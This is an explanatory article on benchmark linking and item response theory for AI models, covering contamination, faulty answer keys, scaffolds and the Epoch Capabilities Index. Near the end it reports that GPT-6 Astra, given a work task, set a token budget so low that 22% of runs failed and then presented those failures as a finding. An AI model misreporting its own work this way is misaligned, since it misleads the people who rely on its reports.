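Training on a type of question can raise a model's score on a test even if the model has never seen the test's questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat earlier ones by an average of 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They chose that date because developers had begun to describe putting question-and-answer data into pretraining, or choosing training data by its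 effect on benchmark scores.

They then fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the same examples. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the newer models led by only half a point on each benchmark, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning could also create the gap. Fine-tuned copies of the older models beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K.

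Two other benchmarks suggest that the newer models had practised the format rather than memorized the questions. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag normally score a model by which of four answers it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Scored this way, newer models had no significant advantage on either benchmark. When the researchers listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU. An ARC question that is a fair anchor in the first format could therefore be biased toward newer models in the second.

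Practice with a question format is harder to spot than a single leaked question because it affects every question in that format. If all ten anchors are multiple-choice questions and all look half a unit easier, none stands out, and the link adds half a unit to the new models' estimated ability.

Whether that credit is wrong depends on the scale's purpose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such training as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Someone who needs mathematics problems solved has no reason to care that the model practised on similar ones, but skill at picking the right letter from a list has little use outside tests. The result compares models at equal compute, and developers have kept using more compute, so it does not mean that progress stopped in 2023. The models compared also date from before developers began to train models to reason at length.

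### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key has the opposite effect. Better models more often reject the answer marked as correct, so the item looks harder for them. If old models choose the marked answer 40% of the time and new models 5%, the new models appear 2.5 units worse on this item. If the other nine anchors correctly place them 2 units higher, the average of all ten puts every new model about 0.45 units too low.

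Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such items among 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. They added an upper limit $d$ to the usual curve:

$$P=c+\frac{d-c}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

Here $c$ is the success rate of a very weak model and $d$ is that of an arbitrarily strong one. For each item, they fitted the curve once with $d=1$, so that the strongest models always choose the marked answer, and once with $d=0$, so that the strongest models never choose it. If the curve with $d=0$ fits better, the marked answer is probably wrong.

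The second curve fitted better for 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key. To decide which keys were wrong, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to combine the judgments of several strong models. Strong models were therefore used both to flag items and to judge them, which may make the method look more accurate than it is, although the researchers also inspected flagged items by hand. Some of the errors are obvious, such as a business etiquette question where the answer marked correct says that Japanese custom is for women to take the lead in meetings.

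Benchmark builders copied some of the errors from older datasets, including GSM8K. An item that appears in two benchmarks may therefore have the same wrong answer key in both, so it can be a convenient but unreliable anchor.

Wrong keys can also help expose leaks, since a model that agrees with them may have learned the key. One of the 114 models, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, is a reward model, which scores other models' answers. It agreed with 78% of the wrong keys that Land and Bikel detected, while other reward models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suggest that its developers may have accidentally trained it on the benchmark data or tuned it too closely to this kind of benchmark, but its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

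### Anchors that have become too easy

An anchor can have a correct key, stay out of the training data and still become useless. How much an item reveals about a test taker's ability is its Fisher information, which in the two-parameter model is

$$I(\theta)=a^2P(1-P)$$

With a slope of 1, an item that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides 0.25 units of information. An item with a 98% chance provides only 0.02, so it takes about 13 of them to match one item at 50%.

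The link becomes less certain when the new models get nearly all the anchors right. With 30 independent new models and ten anchors that they get right half the time, chance alone makes the new side of the link uncertain by about 0.12 units. If they get the anchors right 98% of the time, the uncertainty rises to about 0.41. At 98%, there is also a 55% chance that all 30 models answer a given anchor correctly, in which case its difficulty has no finite estimate.

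Researchers usually remove such items. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, or 8%, because every model other than the reward models gave the same answer, which was usually correct. Li and colleagues discarded items that more than 95% of models got right. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) did the same when condensing six benchmarks from 28,632 items to 858. Anthropic no longer reports automated research tasks whose scores have a maximum, because those tasks do not distinguish between its recent models.

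Removing easy items makes sense for ranking today's models, but those may be the only items an older model could sometimes answer. When no item suits both the oldest and the newest models, testers have to link them through the generations in between. As in chains of school tests, independent errors partly cancel, so four links with an error of 0.1 units each have a combined error of $0.1\times\sqrt{4}=0.2$. Leaks nearly always favor the newer models, so errors of 0.3 at each of the four links would add up and overstate progress by 1.2 units.

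### Finding items that have drifted

An item shows differential item functioning when test takers from different groups have equal ability but different chances of success on it. To find such items, a tester first aligns the two generations' scales using anchor items that seem stable, then checks which of the remaining items differ in difficulty by more than chance would explain. Comparing success rates alone is not enough, because a better generation should do better on nearly every item.

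Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, did this with translated questions. They gave about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, GSM8K problems in 11 languages and MMLU questions in seven. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, an average of 48.3% of the remaining GSM8K items and 31.8% of the remaining MMLU items were significantly easier or harder than in English. The average shift was 1.14 units for GSM8K and 1.50 for MMLU. For Swahili, 69% of the tested MMLU items had shifted.

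Translation probably changes a question more than a new generation of models does, so these numbers are not estimates of drift over time. They do show that many items can shift by a unit or more while the order of models stays nearly the same. When Dhar and colleagues chose half of the GSM8K items using data from one language and scored models on only those items, the ranking still had a typical correlation of 0.95 with the models' ranking on the full test in another language. Such agreement may be enough for choosing the better model, but not for measuring how far apart two models are.

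The slopes were much less stable across languages than the difficulties. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the GSM8K items scored 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for slope. Slopes that drift between model generations would be a problem for mean/mean linking, which relies on them.

Li and colleagues tested drift over time more directly. They estimated the properties of ARC questions from 2,998 models released before May 2024, then used those estimates to measure 322 later models with a short test that picks each question based on the model's earlier answers. In the most precise version, the average error in ability was 0.126 units, compared with 0.084 when they split old and new models at random. The increase is modest, but they defined error as the gap between the ability estimates from the short test and the full set of ARC questions. If many ARC questions had leaked to the later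 models, both estimates would be too high and the gap between them could stay small.

Every check of this kind misses errors that affect all the anchors equally. The leaked anchor in the first example is easy to find because it gives a difference of 4 where the others give 1. A tester could also use the median of the ten differences, which ignores it. But if all ten anchors leak to the same extent, their differences match and the check finds nothing. Detecting that leak takes evidence from outside the anchors.

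### One ability or several

An anchor set can also mislead when no single item is flawed, because models may improve more at some skills than others. Suppose a new generation gains 2 units in mathematics and none in general knowledge. The link shows a gain of 1.6 units if eight of the ten anchors are mathematics questions, but 0.4 if only two are.

Multidimensional IRT deals with this by giving each model several abilities. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, used one general ability and three others:

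$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-a(\theta_g+k_1\theta_1+k_2\theta_2+k_3\theta_3-b)\big)}$$

The general ability $\theta_g$ counts equally on every item, and the weights $k$ show how much an item depends on each of the other three. The researchers fitted this to answers from 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. From a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen items, they could predict its scores on 112 tasks it had not taken, with an average error below 7 percentage points. Predictions based on a single ability were less accurate.

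But Krumdick and colleagues chose the models for each trial at random, so old and new models appeared on both sides. The result therefore does not show that the weights they estimated would hold for the next generation. More dimensions also require more data. Kipnis and colleagues had thousands of models but still estimated only one ability per benchmark, because estimating several reliably takes many more test takers per item.

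Some of the apparent extra abilities may reflect differences in how much models have trained on similar tasks. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks before and after giving every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark. Before fine-tuning, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time on average. Afterwards they agreed about 88% of the time, and a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores. If this holds for larger models, one number could describe quite well what a model can learn to do. It would describe less well what the model can do as released, which is what most benchmark scores measure.

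### Related models as test takers

Educational testers can usually treat students as independent, apart from shared schools and teachers, but many AI models are modified copies of one another. Kipnis and colleagues collected results for 6,875 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Krumdick and colleagues point out that most models on that leaderboard derive from a small number of base models.

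This affects how precisely anyone can estimate an item's difficulty. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, showed in simulations that the error falls with the square root of the number of independent models. Asking one model the same question many times reduces the noise in that model's answer, but does not add a new test taker. Closely related models fall somewhere in between. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much they are worth. If $n$ models come in families of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between relatives' answers to an item beyond what their ability predicts, they are worth

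$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. For 5,000 models in families of 100, that is about 460 if $\rho$ is 0.1 and only 99 if it is 0.5. A tester who treated all 5,000 as independent would then report errors a third or a seventh of their real size.

Which questions are hard also varies between model families. Takayama and Shimizu plotted thousands of models' estimated abilities against their average scores on MMLU's questions about government and politics. Models derived from the French company Mistral's models formed a separate band, with higher estimated abilities than other models with the same average score. A link that relies mostly on one family would therefore build that family's strengths into the scale.

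Land and Bikel dealt with this by choosing models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers with a correlation of 0.8 or more. This removed near-copies but left many related models, with correlations as high as 0.78. Li and colleagues instead estimated the properties of ARC items without any of the 321 models in the Mixtral family, then used those estimates to measure the Mixtral models. The average error was 0.091 units, little more than with a random split, so for that benchmark the item properties carried over to a new family. Related models can help to estimate difficulties, provided that the analyst counts families and not models when calculating the uncertainty.

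### The test includes tools, software and budgets

For AI agents, the equal conditions that equating requires include the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Changing it can matter more than changing the model. Anthropic tested three successive models on a task of making low-level program code run faster:

| Model | Scaffold | Best speedup |
|---|---|---|
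| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Standard | 399× |

With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 looks worse than its predecessor, and with the experimental one it looks better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats a 200× speedup as equivalent to 8 hours of human work and a 300× speedup as equivalent to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 falls just short of 200× with the standard scaffold and far exceeds 300× with the experimental one. These are also best results, not averages, so they depend partly on luck and the number of attempts.

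Tools have a similar effect. Anthropic gave its models questions about scientific figures and charts, and tasks of finding a button or menu in a screenshot, with and without the ability to run Python code:

| Benchmark | Python tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures (FigQA) | No | 58.5% | 79.7% | 21.2 | 1.02 |
| Figures (FigQA) | Yes | 75.1% | 89.0% | 13.9 | 0.99 |
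| Screenshots (ScreenSpot-Pro) | No | 57.7% | 79.5% | 21.8 | 1.04 |
| Screenshots (ScreenSpot-Pro) | Yes | 83.1% | 92.8% | 9.7 | 0.96 |
| Charts (CharXiv) | No | 61.5% | 86.1% | 24.6 | 1.36 |
| Charts (CharXiv) | Yes | 78.9% | 93.2% | 14.3 | 1.30 |

The log-odds of a score $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the same kind of unit as ability in the one-parameter model. In log-odds, the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is almost the same whether both have tools or neither does, although in percentage points tools shrink it by a third or more. The comparison is misleading if only one model has tools. Comparing Opus 4.6 without tools to Mythos Preview with them would give a gap of 1.75 log-odds on FigQA, about 0.76 of which would come from the tools. In some other pairs, tools help one model more than the other. On the screenshot tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Opus 4.6 by 7.3 percentage points without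 tools and trailed it by 0.7 with them.

The scoring rule is also part of the test. Takayama and Shimizu found 22 models with MMLU results from both the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM, another public collection of evaluations. The leaderboard's records contained the probability that a model gave to the correct option, while HELM's recorded whether its answer was right. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 60% gets 0.6 by the first method and, since that is its top choice, full credit by the second. So the same models tended to get higher ability estimates from HELM's data. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers rescored the leaderboard's records by taking each model's most probable option as its answer, but the remaining difference varied in size and direction between models and subjects.

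Reasoning budgets are harder to equalize. Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis partly because these models have extra settings. On BrowseComp, scores rise with the number of tokens a model may use. Mythos Preview used 226,000 tokens per task for its best result, while Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million, so the 3.2-point gap between them would be wider at a smaller budget.

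The same token budget can cover different amounts of text if the tokenizer changes. Anthropic allowed a million tokens for one task, designing RNA sequences. Opus 4.7's tokenizer splits text more finely, so a tester might have to allow up to 1.35 million tokens to cover the same amount of text. Matching cost or time would require different budgets, so the tester has to choose one measure to hold constant across all generations.

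### Repairing the link

Several remedies are available, and each deals with a different problem:

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping items private | Leaks | Models can still practise the format, and outsiders can't check the keys |
| Writing fresh items of the same kind | Leaks, including their size | The new items need linking to the old ones |
| Rerunning old models | Changes in tools, budgets and scoring | Old models may no longer be available |
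| Dropping anchors that drift | A few bad items | Fails if most anchors have drifted |
| Giving every model the same fine-tuning | Unequal practice | Requires access to the models' parameters |

Keeping test questions private is the simplest protection against leaks. The sequences in Anthropic's RNA task were unpublished, which rules out the kind of leak that affected BrowseComp. But testing a model through its developer's service means sending the questions to the developer, so each use carries some risk of a leak.

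Fresh items can reveal a leak that affects every old anchor. If older models get 60% right on both the old and the fresh items, the two sets are about equally hard for them. If newer models then get 85% on the old items and 75% on the fresh ones, scores on the old items overstate their ability by about 0.64 units. The fresh items have to match the old ones in subject and format, or the difference may reflect a skill that only one set tests. Kipnis and colleagues made a second version of *metabench* that shares no items with the first, for people who test a model repeatedly. It guards against tuning a model to the first version, but both versions draw on the same public benchmarks, so a leak from those could affect both.

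A stored model doesn't change, so testers can run it on the old and new tests under the same conditions. Educational testers can't do this with last year's students, who have since learned more. For the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic reran Opus 4.6 on research tasks after discovering that a bug had limited the model to a fifth of its context window. It also retested earlier models on the visual benchmarks after adding tools and replacing a grading model that sometimes produced badly formatted verdicts. If Anthropic had kept the earlier models' old scores, some of the apparent progress would have come from the better grader.

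Adaptive tests can reduce the computation needed for reruns. Li and colleagues needed only 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items to estimate a model's ability with an average error of 0.157 units. Krumdick and colleagues favored items that need little text, which cut the tokens required to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. These savings depend on the item properties still holding for the models being tested, so a short test needs occasional checks against a longer one.

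Giving every model the same fine-tuning is the most direct way to correct for unequal practice, but Zhang and colleagues had to produce 1,464 fine-tuned models to do it, and used none with more than 14 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot do this with closed models unless the developer offers suitable access. The method also measures a model's potential, which should matter to a company choosing a model to adapt, but a company planning to use a model as it is needs the ordinary score.

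Dropping a drifting anchor adds little random error to the link if there are plenty of others. Going from ten anchors to nine raises the error by about 5%. It is harder to decide whether the anchor has really failed. If new models have become unusually good at long calculations, an anchor that needs one will look suspiciously easy for them, and dropping it would remove real progress from the scale. To check, a tester can write a few more questions that need long calculations and give them to both generations. If the new models do equally well on those, the gain on the anchor was real. This check requires working copies of the older models, so keeping them available matters as much as keeping questions secret.

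## The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies these linking methods to several generations of AI models at once. It combines scores on many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one number per model. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scored about 126 in an early version of Epoch AI's published data. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that two models shared the lead at 169 in October 2026. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so the rise comes only from the benchmark results.

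### From many scores to one number

The index uses the two-parameter formula from item response theory:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b))}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are the difficulty and slope of benchmark $b$. A whole benchmark takes the place of the single item used in educational testing, and a model's average score takes the place of a right or wrong answer. The slope therefore depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a slightly better model gets many more of them right.

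Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems and ARC-AGI of abstract puzzles:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

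ARC-AGI separates models with index scores near 145 sharply but is little use for comparing models that score much higher or lower. On these curves, models at 110 and 120 would both score below 1% on ARC-AGI, but about 6% and 12% on WeirdML.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new model only on a hard one, and both scored 73%. A third model scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the third model's capability is 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 30 points harder. The old and new models are each 10 points above the difficulty of the benchmark they were tested on, so the new model is 30 points more capable.

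The slopes also have to be estimated from the data. If two models are run on an easy benchmark and a hard one, and their log-odds of success differ by 1 on the easy benchmark and by 2 on the hard one, the hard one's slope is twice as large.

### The founding study

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score, even after the researchers excluded models with fewer than four results. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the study and employs two of its five authors. Epoch AI describes the index itself as its own independent product.

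The researchers estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. They set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Such numbers mean little on their own, so Ho and colleagues suggest comparing them with familiar models. For example, o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. The researchers also convert the scale into the length of task that a model can complete.

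The gaps that remain after fitting, called residuals, show where one number per model fails to explain its scores. The average $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the fit explains, was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures describe scores used in the fit, so predictions of new scores would probably be less accurate.

Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks.

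### The Bayesian version

The current index keeps the formula but fits it with Bayesian methods, which produce a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. Epoch AI reports the mean of these values as the model's ECI, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The error bars in the founding study showed how far one model's capability could move before the fit became 5% worse, so they can't be read as probability intervals.

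A Bayesian fit also needs a rule for how far scores tend to stray from the curve. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1, and gives each benchmark its own noise level $\sigma_b$. For an expected score of $\mu$,

$$\text{standard deviation}=2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

If $\sigma_b$ is 0.1, scores typically differ from the curve by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, and by 6 points when it is 90%.

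How precisely one score measures a model's capability depends on the benchmark's slope and noise. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 10 percentage points corresponds to about 5 ECI points on WeirdML and 2 on ARC-AGI. The weight of a measurement falls with the square of its error. If the two benchmarks were equally noisy, the difference in slopes would therefore make ARC-AGI count about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model with an ECI near 145, without anyone having chosen that ratio.

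Epoch AI says performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability. This is true for strong models, but easy benchmarks are more informative about weak ones.

A model needs at least four normalized scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0% or 100%. The rule excludes models whose position would depend on scores near the floor or ceiling. As a result, a new model that scores above 90% on nearly every benchmark can't have an ECI until it has been tested on harder ones.

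### Two models without error bars

As in any IRT analysis, the scores do not determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fitting program draws thousands of complete sets of plausible capabilities, and Epoch AI converts each set separately:

$$\text{ECI}_m=130+20\times\frac{C_m-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}}-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

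Here are three invented draws, in which a newer model X has the same raw capability every time:

| Draw | Raw Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Raw GPT-5 | Raw model X | ECI of model X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 160.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 161.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 163.3 |

The conversion moves the uncertainty about the two fixed models onto every other model, so the fixed models have no error bars even though their capability is no better known than before. The added uncertainty is smallest for models that score between the two and grows outside that range. If each fixed model's position has an independent error worth 1 ECI point, the conversion adds an error of about 0.7 points to a model at 140 and 2.2 points to one at 169.

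The leading models share most of this error, since a draw with a low value for GPT-5 raises all of them. The gap between two neighbouring models is therefore more certain than their separate intervals suggest. In the same example, the fixed models add only about 0.2 points of error to the gap between models at 166 and 169. This source of error matters little for judging which of two models is ahead, but it does matter for judging whether a model has reached 170.

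### The index as a link between tests

In educational testing terms, the index is a concurrent calibration linked by shared test takers, and it falls well short of equating. Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering show roughly how much a model's score depends on which benchmarks it has taken. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a general ECI of 160. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports scores for GPT-6 Astra of 170 in mathematics, 164 in software engineering and 166 overall. Claude Fable 5.1 was 2 points behind Astra overall but 3 ahead in software engineering. Astra's score could therefore vary by 6 points depending on which kind of benchmark testers had run, while five of the leading models in October 2026 were within 3 points of one another.

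Fitting the index to benchmark averages creates a weighting problem, because a test with thousands of questions and a test with fifty each count as one score. Suppose a model has four equally informative scores. Three point to a capability of 150 and the fourth, on coding, points to 160, so the estimate is about 152.5. If the coding benchmark's makers then publish it as two benchmarks, and the model gets the same result on each half, the estimate rises to 154. Its interval also narrows by about a tenth, although the split adds no new information.

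Splitting a benchmark in two gives it more weight because some of the scatter comes from models being unusually good or bad at a whole subject, as with Claude models and code, and both halves share that scatter. If the noise came only from the limited number of questions, each half would be noisier and count for about half as much, so the total weight would stay about the same. Ho and colleagues already rate the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, as a separate benchmark. They have a good reason, since it is much harder than the rest, but models specially trained for mathematics benefit twice.

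Elicitation also varies between scores. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself with a consistent setup, but Ho and colleagues note that scores from outside sources generally come from different scaffolds. The gain that Claude Opus 4.6 got from Python tools on FigQA would correspond to 9.5 ECI points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, and 3.6 on one with ARC-AGI's. Averaging with nine other equally informative scores would reduce the effect to a point or less. Averaging would not remove the effect if newer models had better tools on most of their benchmarks.

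Developers reported many of the scores on older benchmarks themselves, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they may have picked flattering ones. Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this bias because their results are published whatever the outcome. Training aimed at the benchmarks is harder to correct for. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of it. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

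The index offers some protection when a model is unusually good at only one benchmark. In the early data, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny coding model from 2024, solved 35% of GSM8K's word problems, compared with 21% for LLaMA-13B from 2023. Its ECI was still 16 points lower because its other results pulled it down. However, the index doesn't protect against practice with a question format that many benchmarks share.

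The difficulty of new, hard benchmarks is poorly known. If a model with an ECI of 150 scores 2% on one, the benchmark could have a difficulty of 169 and a slope of 0.2, or a difficulty of 199 and a slope of 0.08. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where few models have done well. Scores from later models will settle the difficulty, but the first models to do well on a new benchmark have often saturated the older ones, so their ECI depends heavily on the benchmarks whose difficulty is least certain.

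At the high end, the fitted curve rises to 100% even for benchmarks whose answer keys contain errors, which makes the strongest models look weaker than they are.

### Old scores that move

Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results can shift models whose own scores have not changed. Two early fits, based on similar but not identical data, give a sense of the size of the shifts. The middle column below converts the founding study's values to the ECI scale by lining up Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5:

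| Model | Founding study, converted | Early ECI (147 models, 39 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.7 | 126.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 136.5 |
| o1-mini (high effort) | 138.2 | 136.8 |
| Grok 4 | 146.4 | 145.9 |
| o3 (high effort) | 146.4 | 144.3 |

The two fits show almost the same long-run trend, but Grok 4 and o3 tie in one and are 1.7 points apart in the other. Scores for newer models can differ more. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164, but Mantell and Stewart give them 169 and 166. The difference may come from extra benchmark results for the two models or from refitting everything else. A rule that took effect at an ECI of 168 would apply to Astra under Mantell and Stewart's scores but not under Lee's. Anyone who writes an ECI threshold into a rule therefore has to keep the version of the data and code that it came from.

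### Equal steps

Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. Under the formula, a gain of 10 points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 always multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, which takes a model from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. As with growth across school grades, the scores can't show whether those two gains are equally impressive.

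The spacing also depends on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because it was the simplest one that levels off at both ends. With most other curves, models that are far apart would stay in the same order, but statements such as "progress was twice as fast this year" might no longer hold.

### Claudiness

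The single scale also assumes that capability is one thing. Epoch AI supports this with rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, drawn from a set of 17. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at most others. In a later analysis, Epoch AI cautioned that two benchmarks with results from a long period can correlate strongly even if they rank current models quite differently, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. This matters especially for comparisons between generations.

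Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single capability score leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first. The data covered benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The analysis filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

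The largest component, which captured about half of the variation and had positive weights on all its main benchmarks, looks like general capability. The second component was only borderline significant. It had positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights on tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

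The same analysis offers two explanations for the large general component. Models may have one underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or they may have many separate abilities that rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for training in each. Claudiness is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The fine-tuning experiment by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt suggests one underlying ability, because models' rankings agreed more after the models had received equal fine-tuning.

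The two explanations predict the same benchmark scores but make different predictions about skills that nobody has trained or tested. A model with an ECI of 170 should be good at those skills too if one ability determines performance on everything, but its ECI reveals little about them if the abilities are separate.

### Adding people to the scale

The limits of a single scale are more obvious when people take the tests, because no one order of difficulty can fit both people and models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

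In 2026 researchers outside Epoch AI rebuilt the index with four ability scores per model instead of one, and added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence (the abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and a "legacy" ability for older question-answering tests. Leading models beat every human group on science, trailed experts on the puzzles, and roughly matched a skilled generalist on agentic tasks. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single-ability version did.

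The extra detail made the fit less stable. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and without further assumptions repeated runs found different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore required the fit to rate experts at least as high as less skilled people on every ability, and built in an expectation that each new model in a family improves on the last. The data could override that expectation, but where scores are scarce the expectation can produce an apparent improvement between generations that no test has measured. Even with these assumptions, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently. The "legacy" ability was the weakest basis for comparing generations, because no leading model had been tested on the benchmarks that define it most clearly.

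Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability isn't a single number. They defend treating it as one because methods for combining benchmarks were largely untried, so it made sense to test how well the simplest version would work, and because its rankings broadly match users' experience. The four-ability version gives some support to this choice, because it shows how many assumptions a richer model needs when the data are so sparse.

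Epoch AI addresses specialization by publishing indexes for particular fields. These rest on less evidence, since a model needs only two scores between 5% and 95% in a field, compared with four between 10% and 90% for the general index. There is also a cybersecurity index, which uses benchmarks that the general index leaves out. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on it, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests.

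### A check against real work

In addition to using benchmarks, Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, experiment design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on data centers. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help.

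Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements for a human employee's work. They count that score as a failure because a manager would reject or revise the work. In one task, Astra set a token budget so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. The two leading models were 3 points apart on the general index at the time, which is roughly consistent with their equal scores on this work.

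The index and the work tasks agreed less in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors of both models, which were roughly tied in the top two places on the index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

In log-odds, the gap between 82% and 65% is about 0.9. Under the formula, a gap that size corresponds to a difference of about 4 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, or about 11 on one as shallow as WeirdML. The two models have nearly the same ECI, so the formula would predict a much smaller gap. Some of the discrepancy may be chance, because with 11 tasks, a 17-point lead could come from differences of about 62 percentage points on just three. The tasks also come from a single employer with its own taste in charts and prose.

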